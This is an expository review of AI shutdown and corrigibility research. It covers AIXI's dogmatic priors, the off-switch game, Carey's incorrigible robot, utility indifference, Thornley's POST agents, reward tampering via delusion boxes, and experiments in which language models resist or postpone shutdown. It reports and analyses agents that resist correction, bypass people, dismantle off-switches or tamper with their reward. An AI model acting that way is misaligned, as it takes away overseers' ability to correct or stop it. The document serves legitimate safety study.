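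Even the favourable theorem would not show that joint AIXI acts well, because an agent can learn to predict the results of the actions it takes without learning that an untried action would be better. For example, someone who only ever plays one slot machine can learn exactly what it pays without discovering that the one next to it pays ten times as much.

### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

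AIXI itself can get stuck in this way. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly the *universal Turing machine*, that runs it. AIXI's definition leaves the choice of machine open, and Leike and Hutter showed that an unfortunate choice can cause AIXI to get stuck.

They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and with AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For some small number $\varepsilon$, the new prior is

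$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same percepts, so its observations don't change their weights. The threatening environment $\nu$ keeps a weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ keeps $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating yields no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it won't try anything else until the value it expects from $\pi$ falls to 1% of the maximum.

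Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. In their example, AIXI predicts bits for a reward of 1 per correct answer, and they choose a $\pi$ that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per step forever, although it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. The threat has no effect on an agent that looks only one step ahead, because the punishment comes after that step.

Unlike the failure of joint AIXI, this failure happens when the agent runs, and the agent's own choices keep it going. An on-policy theorem by Hutter guarantees that AIXI meanwhile learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following. The adversary now chooses the prior instead of the actions.

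| Design | What the adversary chooses | What happens | Does it apply when the agent chooses its own actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI in the echo world | Every action | It never settles on the right prediction | Unknown |
| Normalised joint AIXI in deterministic worlds | Every action | It learns to predict | Yes |
| AIXI with a dogmatic prior | The prior | It follows a foolish policy | Yes |

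The dogmatic prior refutes the claim that AIXI does well with every universal prior, but it doesn't show that AIXI gets stuck with a sensible one, so a defender of AIXI needs some way to tell the two apart. One idea is to require that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short extra program. But the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or about 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with about as many bits as it takes to describe $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the ordinary machine. If $\pi$ is simple, the test barely excludes anything, and it also depends on which machine counts as ordinary. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

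A bad machine does much less damage to a pure predictor than to AIXI. The predictor makes at most a constant number of extra errors, because it keeps receiving data regardless of what it predicts. AIXI has to act to get its data, and the prior can lead it to avoid the necessary actions.

### Could any general agent do better?

In his January 2025 essay, Wyeth argues that this is not a defect. The choice of machine gives AIXI some knowledge about the world, he says, and an agent with bad information may reasonably decide that exploring is too risky. Its operators can correct its beliefs by showing it a suitable history instead of leaving it to find out for itself. He considers this the best one can expect from a general agent.

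His remedy works against the simplest dogmatic prior. Suppose the operators override AIXI once and take an action that deviates from $\pi$. Under $\nu$, every later reward must be zero, so a single positive reward refutes $\nu$ and leaves AIXI with its ordinary prior. But a demonstration can refute only the predictions it tests. If the prior predicts punishment only for deviations after the thousandth step, a harmless deviation at the fifth step is no evidence against that prediction. Operators who don't know which punishments the prior predicts can't be sure which history to show AIXI.

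The claim that no general agent could do better is harder to judge. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, and with any universal prior, the gap between what BayesExp earns and the most it could earn from its current position shrinks to zero on average over time. AIXI provably lacks this property.

Leike and Hutter note that to meet this standard, BayesExp must take actions it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because the most reward it could earn from there may be close to zero, which would make anything it does nearly optimal. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) states that agents that meet this standard or a stricter version of it are certain to die. HeavenHell is a small example of the same danger.

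Wyeth is therefore right that AIXI's caution is not simply a mistake that more exploration would fix. But he defends what AIXI does given its prior, while Leike and Hutter object to the prior itself. If AIXI faces two harmless slot machines, with a dogmatic prior it plays the first one forever, while with a better prior it would try both. The dogmatic version is plainly not the best general agent for that situation, and it will never learn this from what it observes.

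### What the unproved failure led to

According to Wyeth and Hutter, MIRI researchers developed *reflective AIXI* in 2015 because they presumed, without a proof, that joint AIXI fails. They had observed that joint AIXI's own behaviour is too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe, so they looked for a set of hypotheses that would include the agent.

Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that programs can query about each other. A program can query whether another program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if that other program uses the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program queries whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would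 never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold at which random answers are allowed.

An agent with access to such an oracle can have hypotheses that use the oracle too, and one of them can describe the agent correctly. The agent's hypotheses can then account for its own actions, so the usual convergence theorems apply to the histories it produces. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a program can approach a suitable oracle by revising its answers for as long as it runs, though no one will know at any point how close it is. Reflective AIXI is still an unbounded agent, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would handle improving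 itself.

Kusum proved that the reflective version of $M$, which has an oracle, learns any computable rule about selected bits, even if the adversary makes the other bits as unhelpful as possible. The proof compares the predictor with an imaginary rival that applies the rule wherever it can and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With an oracle, this rival is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor can never do much worse than the rival. The ordinary $M$ has no such hypothesis, because no program can reproduce its forecasts. The result also covers rules that involve chance, the case that remains open for the normalised predictor. If the rule and a fixed overhead together take 100 bits to describe, the forecasts will be off by more than one half at most about 139 times on average, however long the sequence continues.

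MIRI's diagnosis was correct whether or not joint AIXI fails, because joint AIXI's hypotheses do leave out the agent. That is why a presumed failure could lead to a good design. Reflective AIXI's success is not evidence that joint AIXI would have done badly.

Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but for a different reason. AIXI plans by searching through every possible future at every step, and much of that work is lost when the next percept arrives. Self-AIXI instead learns to predict what it will do later, and chooses its next action assuming those predictions are right. Game-playing systems such as MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves that a search recommends. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

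Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that it is "sensible off-policy", a condition on how it values situations that it doesn't enter. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. He illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, an agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim stays on the beach, so it never learns that it would have swum. It is stuck for the same reason as AIXI with a dogmatic prior, except that its pessimistic belief is about its own behaviour.

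The same distrust can be useful. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it will misbehave there. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost as well as possible, but later marked the theorem as broken. His proof had overlooked that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

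The *embedded Bayesian agents* in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combine both lines of work. Like joint AIXI, they predict their actions and percepts together, so they treat their own choices as evidence. They use reflective oracles so that their hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents expect from the start that others will resemble them. This expectation helps two copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When several such agents interact, they provably approach a state in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that none of the agents ever tries.

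## Does the failure rest on an assumption that designers can secure?

The proof that Self-AIXI matches AIXI relies on the assumption that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy. Many safety results similarly guarantee good behaviour as long as some assumption holds, and a critic can drop the assumption and describe an agent that misbehaves. How much such a failure counts against the design depends on whether its builders could make the assumption true.

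### A robot that gains by waiting

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot wants whatever is good for the person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

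Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ on average.

In general, let $U$ be the value of the action and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person allows it. Waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

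$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always judges correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the person. The robot doesn't need a rule requiring obedience, because it has a reason to wait: it can learn from the person's decision whether the action would help.

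If the person makes the wrong call with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 14e$. This value is 4.6 if the person errs 10% of the time, and it falls below zero when $e$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Even then, this robot would switch itself off rather than act, because the action has a negative expected value. A more confident robot may prefer to bypass the person.

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting at once | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
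|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain of +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge, and it bypasses an imperfect one. If its certainty is mistaken and the true odds are still 0.6 and 0.4, it gets −2 on average by acting, compared with 4.6 by waiting.

Bypassing a person is sometimes acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against simply making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

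The result also depends on what the robot and the person each know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, then consult that source before deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two see different things. For example, suppose the robot has discovered that the action is worth 10, but the person knows only the original odds and would stop it. The robot gets 10 by acting and 0 by waiting. In the model, acting is also good for the person, but the person can't tell this robot from one that is wrongly certain.

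### Carey's faulty robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of errors in the robot's own model for later work, and Ryan Carey took it up in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In *CIRL* (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. An *incorrigible* system resists correction.

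In Carey's game, the person's wishes depend on a number $\theta$, which the person knows but the robot does not. It is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The person gives the robot an order, which the robot may ignore. In 90% of cases, the robot has the correct formula. In the other 10%, its programmers have made a sign error, and it maximises $2 + 52\theta$ and treats this formula as correct.

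The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so no way of giving orders makes the average positive. The faulty robot is as unsure about $\theta$ as the working one, but this uncertainty doesn't help because it expects the risky action to be better for either value of $\theta$.

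Carey then adds a shutdown option at a point the robot reaches after choosing the risky route, and tries several ways to make it work.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores it | Negative |
| Programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can go around the point where it would receive the order | Goes around | Negative |
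| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| Same, with a shutdown reward equal to what it expected from continuing, and a small cost for going around | Shuts down | Positive |
| Same, with a small benefit for going around | Goes around | Negative |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the person orders the safe action first. If the robot works, it takes that action and the reward is 1. If it is faulty, it takes the risky route instead, and the person then shuts it down, which gives a reward of 0.

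Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain robots are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove this module and some incentive to keep it, even if there are errors in its reward function, prior or list of actions. He thinks describing such a system within CIRL is quite feasible.

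### Refutation or statement of an assumption?

Carey's game refutes the broad claim that a robot will accept correction as long as it is uncertain about what people want. It doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which is narrower because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct given its evidence. *The Veto Variable* therefore cites his result as one of the limits on when a robot will defer. But the theorem's assumption is awkward to rely on, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which designers have made a mistake.

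Defenders have several answers. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a robot's willingness to disobey is a feature or a bug. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that when a robot with correct beliefs disobeys a person, the person is no worse off on average. They also proposed a safeguard for robots with incorrect beliefs. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, then checks whether its model predicted those orders. If the model didn't, the robot defers to the person permanently.

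This check could catch Carey's sign error. When $\theta$ is 1, the faulty robot expects the person to order the risky action, but the person keeps ordering the safe one. Carey therefore describes a different fault, in which a robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts every order correctly during the trial period, and afterwards it always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

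A designer could also give the robot some doubt about its own formula. In the off-switch example, a robot that thinks people err 1% of the time will wait if it assigns at least a 0.5% probability to the action being bad. If it thinks people err 10% of the time, that threshold rises to about 5.3%. A little doubt is therefore enough if it concerns the right thing. Carey replies that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers would use approximations, which could also contain errors.

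Thorstad (2026) defends the idea behind the off-switch game in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that an emphatic request to shut down is strong evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and that most agents that care about people would act on it. Anyone who expects an agent to cause a catastrophe after such a warning must assume that it is badly confused about what people want or doesn't much care. Carey's faulty robot is confused about what people want, but Carey simply stipulates that the error occurs 10% of the time.

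Designers can therefore secure the assumption against errors they have thought of, and a trial period will reveal some of the others. Carey's objection applies in full to errors that nobody anticipated and that don't affect the robot's predictions. His game proves that such errors can defeat the design, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in a real system.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

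*Utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, is an older approach that doesn't rely on the robot learning anything from the person. An agent that shuts down receives whatever reward it expected from continuing. If it expected 100, it gets 100 either way, so it has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button.

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, tested this idea against a longer list of requirements. In Thorstad's summary, the agent should tolerate or help its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control over it as it changes.

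An indifferent agent has no reason to do the repairs. If the button breaks and fixing it would lower the agent's utility from 100 to 99, the agent leaves it broken. If the agent can gain 1 by using a working button's parts for something else, it will scrap the button. This happens in the last row of Carey's table. He calls his version of utility indifference very naive, but he also considers a stricter one that keeps the agent exactly indifferent at every moment. Such an agent often has no preferred action. If the person breaks the ties, the person makes every decision that affects the chance of shutdown, and there is little point in having an autonomous agent.

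These failures count more heavily against the design than the sign error does against the off-switch game. The sign error requires a programmer's mistake, but an indifferent agent neglects its button even when built exactly as intended, because the equal payoffs that stop it from defending itself also give it no reason to maintain the button.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind. If an agent maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, no choice of reward satisfies all of the paper's corrigibility criteria in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero or tamper with its reward to fix it at a high value. The paper avoids this result by replacing the single reward with several in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it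 has satisfied the safety rewards.

### Thornley's neutral agent

The philosopher Elliott Thornley also drops a standard assumption. In 2024 he proved that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better after shutdown. His *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents that have no preference either way.

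POST stands for *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time this takes. A paperclip-making agent that satisfies POST prefers three paperclips to two if both trajectories have the same length. It chooses at random between a short trajectory and a long one, even if the long one contains far more paperclips. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever trajectory was given a small bonus.

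Real agents can't choose a length outright, because every action leaves some chance of early shutdown and some chance of late shutdown. Thornley derives *Neutrality* from POST and several conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. Roughly, a neutral agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. He compares such an agent to a customer at an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel.

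In his main example, the agent can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip.

| | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing it is better by one paperclip in both columns, and so allows shutdown.

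Thornley's conclusion that such agents never resist shutdown depends on a condition he calls *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for every length and better for some. He thinks this is almost always true, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals.

The last two rows of Carey's table differ on this point. If an agent can make extra paperclips from the parts of its button, dismantling the button is better for every length, and a neutral agent will do it. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which an agent builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He replies that this resistance is accidental, and that designers can install several ways to shut the agent down so that it is unlikely to block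 all of them by chance. That answers the factory case well, but not the case of an agent that can gain by dismantling every switch it finds. Designers could then try to make tampering less worthwhile for the agent, and Thornley notes that even a weak and patchy aversion to tampering would help.

Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested another kind of exception. Suppose the agent would take surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its own power, and would then expect to make 10 paperclips in total instead of 2 if shutdown comes late. Resisting is then worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle whether the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving with almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist as weakly as possible, and in his example it raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown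 only from 10% to 10.01%. But this answer depends on how the agent interprets evidence, which POST doesn't control.

### Failures that POST inherits, and what it costs

Thornley strengthens the condition to make neutral agents useful. The agent adds up the value it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is, which lets it invest. If it can have \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 later, it compares $1 + 1$ with $0 + 3$ and waits for the \$3.

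Ignoring these probabilities has a side effect that Soares and colleagues had already found in earlier proposals and called *managing the news*. In Thornley's version, a coin toss decides whether the agent has a chance to earn \$3 more. If the toss is favourable, the agent's operators will probably shut it down before it can collect. The agent can build a helper in advance that will resist shutdown after a favourable toss. It does so because early shutdown yields \$2 with or without the helper, while the helper raises the average total given late shutdown from \$2.50 to \$3.33 by increasing the share of late shutdowns that follow a favourable toss.

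Thornley accepts that this failure transfers to his design, but he doesn't expect it to matter much. The agent must be able to commit itself before the toss, because afterwards it has no reason to pay for resistance. Building a helper also has a cost, and in this example the helper would not be worth building if it cost more than about \$0.42 at each length.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn \$1 legally or steal \$2, and either way will earn another \$100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing reduces its chance of still running from 99% to 1%. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it \$2 rather than \$1 if it is shut down and \$102 rather than \$101 if it is not. Its owner can expect \$3 if it steals, compared with \$100 if it earns the money legally. Thornley replies that the owner can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which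 would not be possible with an agent that resisted shutdown.

Thorstad thinks such losses are a lot to give up for safety. He compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they reason that, whether or not they end up in jail, they would be better off not paying. Thornley answers a similar comparison by saying that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of those outcomes to the other, and a neutral agent has no preference between lengths. This answer defends the agent's rationality, but the owner in the last example is still \$97 worse off.

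POST does require less of designers than the off-switch game. They need to instil one fairly simple pattern of choice rather than a correct picture of what people want. The derivation does not show whether training can instil that pattern, or whether resistance in fact has a downside for the agent.

### Tests on language models

Most shutdown tests measure what existing models do, without checking whether the models meet the assumptions of any theorem. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

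Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A request in the user's prompt to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave allowing shutdown priority over every other instruction. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their rules, and some then interfered up to 97% of the time.

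Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), traced the behaviour to conflicting instructions. When they told three models to comply with shutdown by continuing to request the next task, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it with a better one, the opposite of what we would expect if the models wanted to survive. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Since every model had an unfinished task, the original results are also poor evidence for the power-seeking theorems, which concern most possible goals.

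In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown requests across a wider variety of tasks. They took recorded sessions of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a request to shut down, and observed what each model did next. Seven models were given six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, making 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The sessions came in three sets, on which the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.

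In an earlier set of runs without signatures, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23.0%, compared with zero when it could check signatures. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. The right response to these requests is to carry on, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 stopped in one case and Qwen in none.

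In the off-switch game, a robot has more reason to defer to a more reliable person, and most of these models complied more when they could confirm who was asking. But a model that simply obeys its operator and distrusts other text would do the same, so the results don't show that models treat a shutdown request as evidence about what people want.

Some models confirmed the signature and continued anyway, which accounted for 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in sessions from real developers. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Carey's faulty robot also ignores a genuine order, but nobody knows what reward, if any, Kimi is maximising, so the test can't show that Kimi has the same fault. The test also measures only compliance, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator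 into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score.

One experiment directly tests a prediction from a toy model. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues, including Thornley, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to choose at random between short and long trajectories while still choosing the best option of each length. The reward for a given length shrank each time the model picked that length again, so the model did best by varying its choices. After 2,048 training prompts, both models picked the long trajectory about half the time.

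The models then faced 500 problems of a kind they had not trained on. In each problem, as in the paperclip example, a model could raise its expected score by accepting a lower score at every trajectory length to make a longer trajectory more likely. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing this from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on almost none afterwards.

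Training therefore moved both models in the direction Thornley's argument predicts, on problems unlike those they had practised. But a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, and Qwen still gave that choice a probability of 0.30. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when this would have improved its score at every length, which Neutrality doesn't require. Thornley's proof applies to agents that satisfy its conditions exactly, and it sets no limit on how often an agent that only roughly satisfies them will resist shutdown.

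## Do trained networks choose as the ideal agents do?

The gap between Thornley's ideal agent and the trained Qwen and Llama models is also relevant to a much older warning about AIXI, that an agent built to maximise reward will take control of its own reward signal. The warning is well founded for agents that closely resemble AIXI. It applies to a trained neural network only if the network also chooses actions for their expected reward, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such networks.

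### Why an ideal agent tampers with its inputs

The delusion box that Ring and Orseau described in 2011 sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to alter any input from the world, including rewards, before receiving it. An agent that maximises reward can therefore program the box to report the highest possible reward forever, whatever happens outside.

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the box can report 1 per step, and programming it takes five steps without reward. Over $m$ steps, work earns $0.6m$ and the box earns $m-5$. An agent that knows this will use the box if it counts rewards over at least 13 steps.

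Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the box. An agent that seeks a goal can make its observations show that it has reached the goal, and one that tries to predict its observations can make them trivially predictable. They argued that an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations that rule out hypotheses about the world, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from data it wrote itself. The agents that tamper have objectives they can satisfy by rewriting their own inputs. Intelligence alone doesn't explain the tampering, because all these agents have unlimited computing power.

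In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent would look for such a shortcut even if nobody had built one for it. They imagine a magic box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that the reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can find out which is true by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it to the camera.

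Suppose 100 steps remain, ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, and the test wastes one step if the reward depends on the box. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability $p$, it expects a total reward of $100p + 59.4(1-p)$ from running the test and 60 from never running it. The test is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 1.5%. If the paper works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing it.

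This argument assumes that the agent can think of both hypotheses, isn't strongly biased towards the one its designers intended, gives up little by running the test, and plans rationally about what is worth learning. To conclude that people would lose control, Cohen and colleagues also assume that there is some way to secure the reward and that an advanced agent would beat anyone who tried to stop it. Most of these assumptions concern ability, and networks come closer to meeting them as they improve. The assumption about planning also concerns motive, because planning rationally here means comparing plans by the reward the agent expects from them.

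### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems had treated reward as the agent's goal. He rejected that view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that people were confusing what a training process rewards with what the trained network pursues.

AIXI's formula compares plans by expected reward. In *policy gradient* training, a common form of reinforcement learning, reward does a different job. After the network takes an action $a$ in a situation $x$, the training algorithm adjusts it:

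$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

$\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $R$ is the reward, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the last term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. A high reward makes the network more likely to repeat what it did. The rule doesn't require the network to predict $R$ or to represent reward at all.

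*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses Turner's example of a robot whose network learns to pick up trash to illustrate a *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. For example, one pattern might trigger a grabbing movement whenever trash appears near the centre of view. Training strengthens patterns that lead to reward. If the robot never pressed its own reward button during training, no update strengthened a pattern for pressing it. A robot that later understood the button might even avoid it, since pressing it could train the robot to stop caring about trash.

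Turner held that whether a network came to care about reward would depend on which patterns training happened to strengthen, so nobody can deduce it from the fact that the training used rewards. In Hesse's account of analogy, comparing plans by expected reward is a known feature of AIXI, but whether the network does the same is an open question.

### ThermodynamicBot and PolicyGradientBot

Two commenters in an online discussion disagreed about whether a flawed measure of value would ruin an agent. They eventually suspected they were picturing different agents, so they named the designs.

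ThermodynamicBot has a detailed model of the world and a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every possible future. It selects a future $h$ with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

and takes the action that this future contains. $T$ works like a temperature. When it is low, the agent nearly always selects one of the futures with the highest utility. PolicyGradientBot has no such step. It is a large network that turns observations into actions, and its tendencies come from rewards it received in the past.

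Suppose there are a million possible plans. All but one have a utility of 10, and $U$ mistakenly gives the remaining plan, which is harmful, a utility of 30. With $T = 1$, each ordinary plan has a weight of $e^{10}$ and the harmful one has a weight of $e^{30}$, about 485 million times as much. ThermodynamicBot therefore chooses the harmful plan 99.8% of the time. Raising $T$ to 2 reduces this to about 2%, but it would make the agent equally unlikely to choose a plan that really was worth 30, because the formula uses only the utility that $U$ assigns.

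PolicyGradientBot does not use $U$ to choose its actions. If its trainers use $U$ to set rewards, the mistake in $U$ affects it only through the rewards for plans it tries. With a uniform starting policy and 1,000 training attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of trying the harmful plan. It could still learn something harmful, because the reward for an ordinary plan may also be wrong, or it may try the harmful plan in a much longer run.

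A commenter pointed out that ThermodynamicBot would not use a delusion box to convince itself it was rich. It judges plans before acting, and its model correctly predicts that it would have no money after such a plan, so it doesn't matter that it would be satisfied afterwards. But if $U$ rates counterfeit money above real money, the bot will print counterfeit money. Defining utility over the state of the world therefore removes the failure that Ring and Orseau found, but the agent will still act on any mistake in the definition.

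The second commenter doubted that a trained agent would come up with the counterfeiting plan, because training would have shaped its planning around ways of earning real money and it would tend to propose more of those. The first replied that an agent able to think of opening a restaurant or a printing shop could surely think of counterfeiting, which is quite similar to running a printing shop. The second agreed that the agent could think of the plan but did not agree that it would want to carry it out.

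They disagreed most about a third design, ActorCriticBot. Many reinforcement learners have two parts: a *critic*, which estimates how well things will go, and an *actor*, which chooses actions and learns from the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic overvalues blue diamonds. One commenter expected the actor to absorb this bias and perhaps paint the diamonds blue if it found a bucket of blue paint. The other answered that an actor doesn't search for whatever the critic would rate highest. If it never painted anything in training, the critic never gave it feedback that would make it more likely to paint. Either outcome is possible, depending on how broadly the actor generalises from a preference for blue.

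ThermodynamicBot's defender also answered the objection that no computer could examine every future. For some kinds of world model, an efficient calculation gives exactly the same probabilities. A neural network could approximate this calculation. It would miss some plans, but there is no reason to expect it to miss mainly the harmful ones, and better training would help it find both good and harmful plans. This is a fair reply, and it matches Soares's argument that an approximation of something unsound is probably unsound too, but it applies only to agents that try to approximate the formula.

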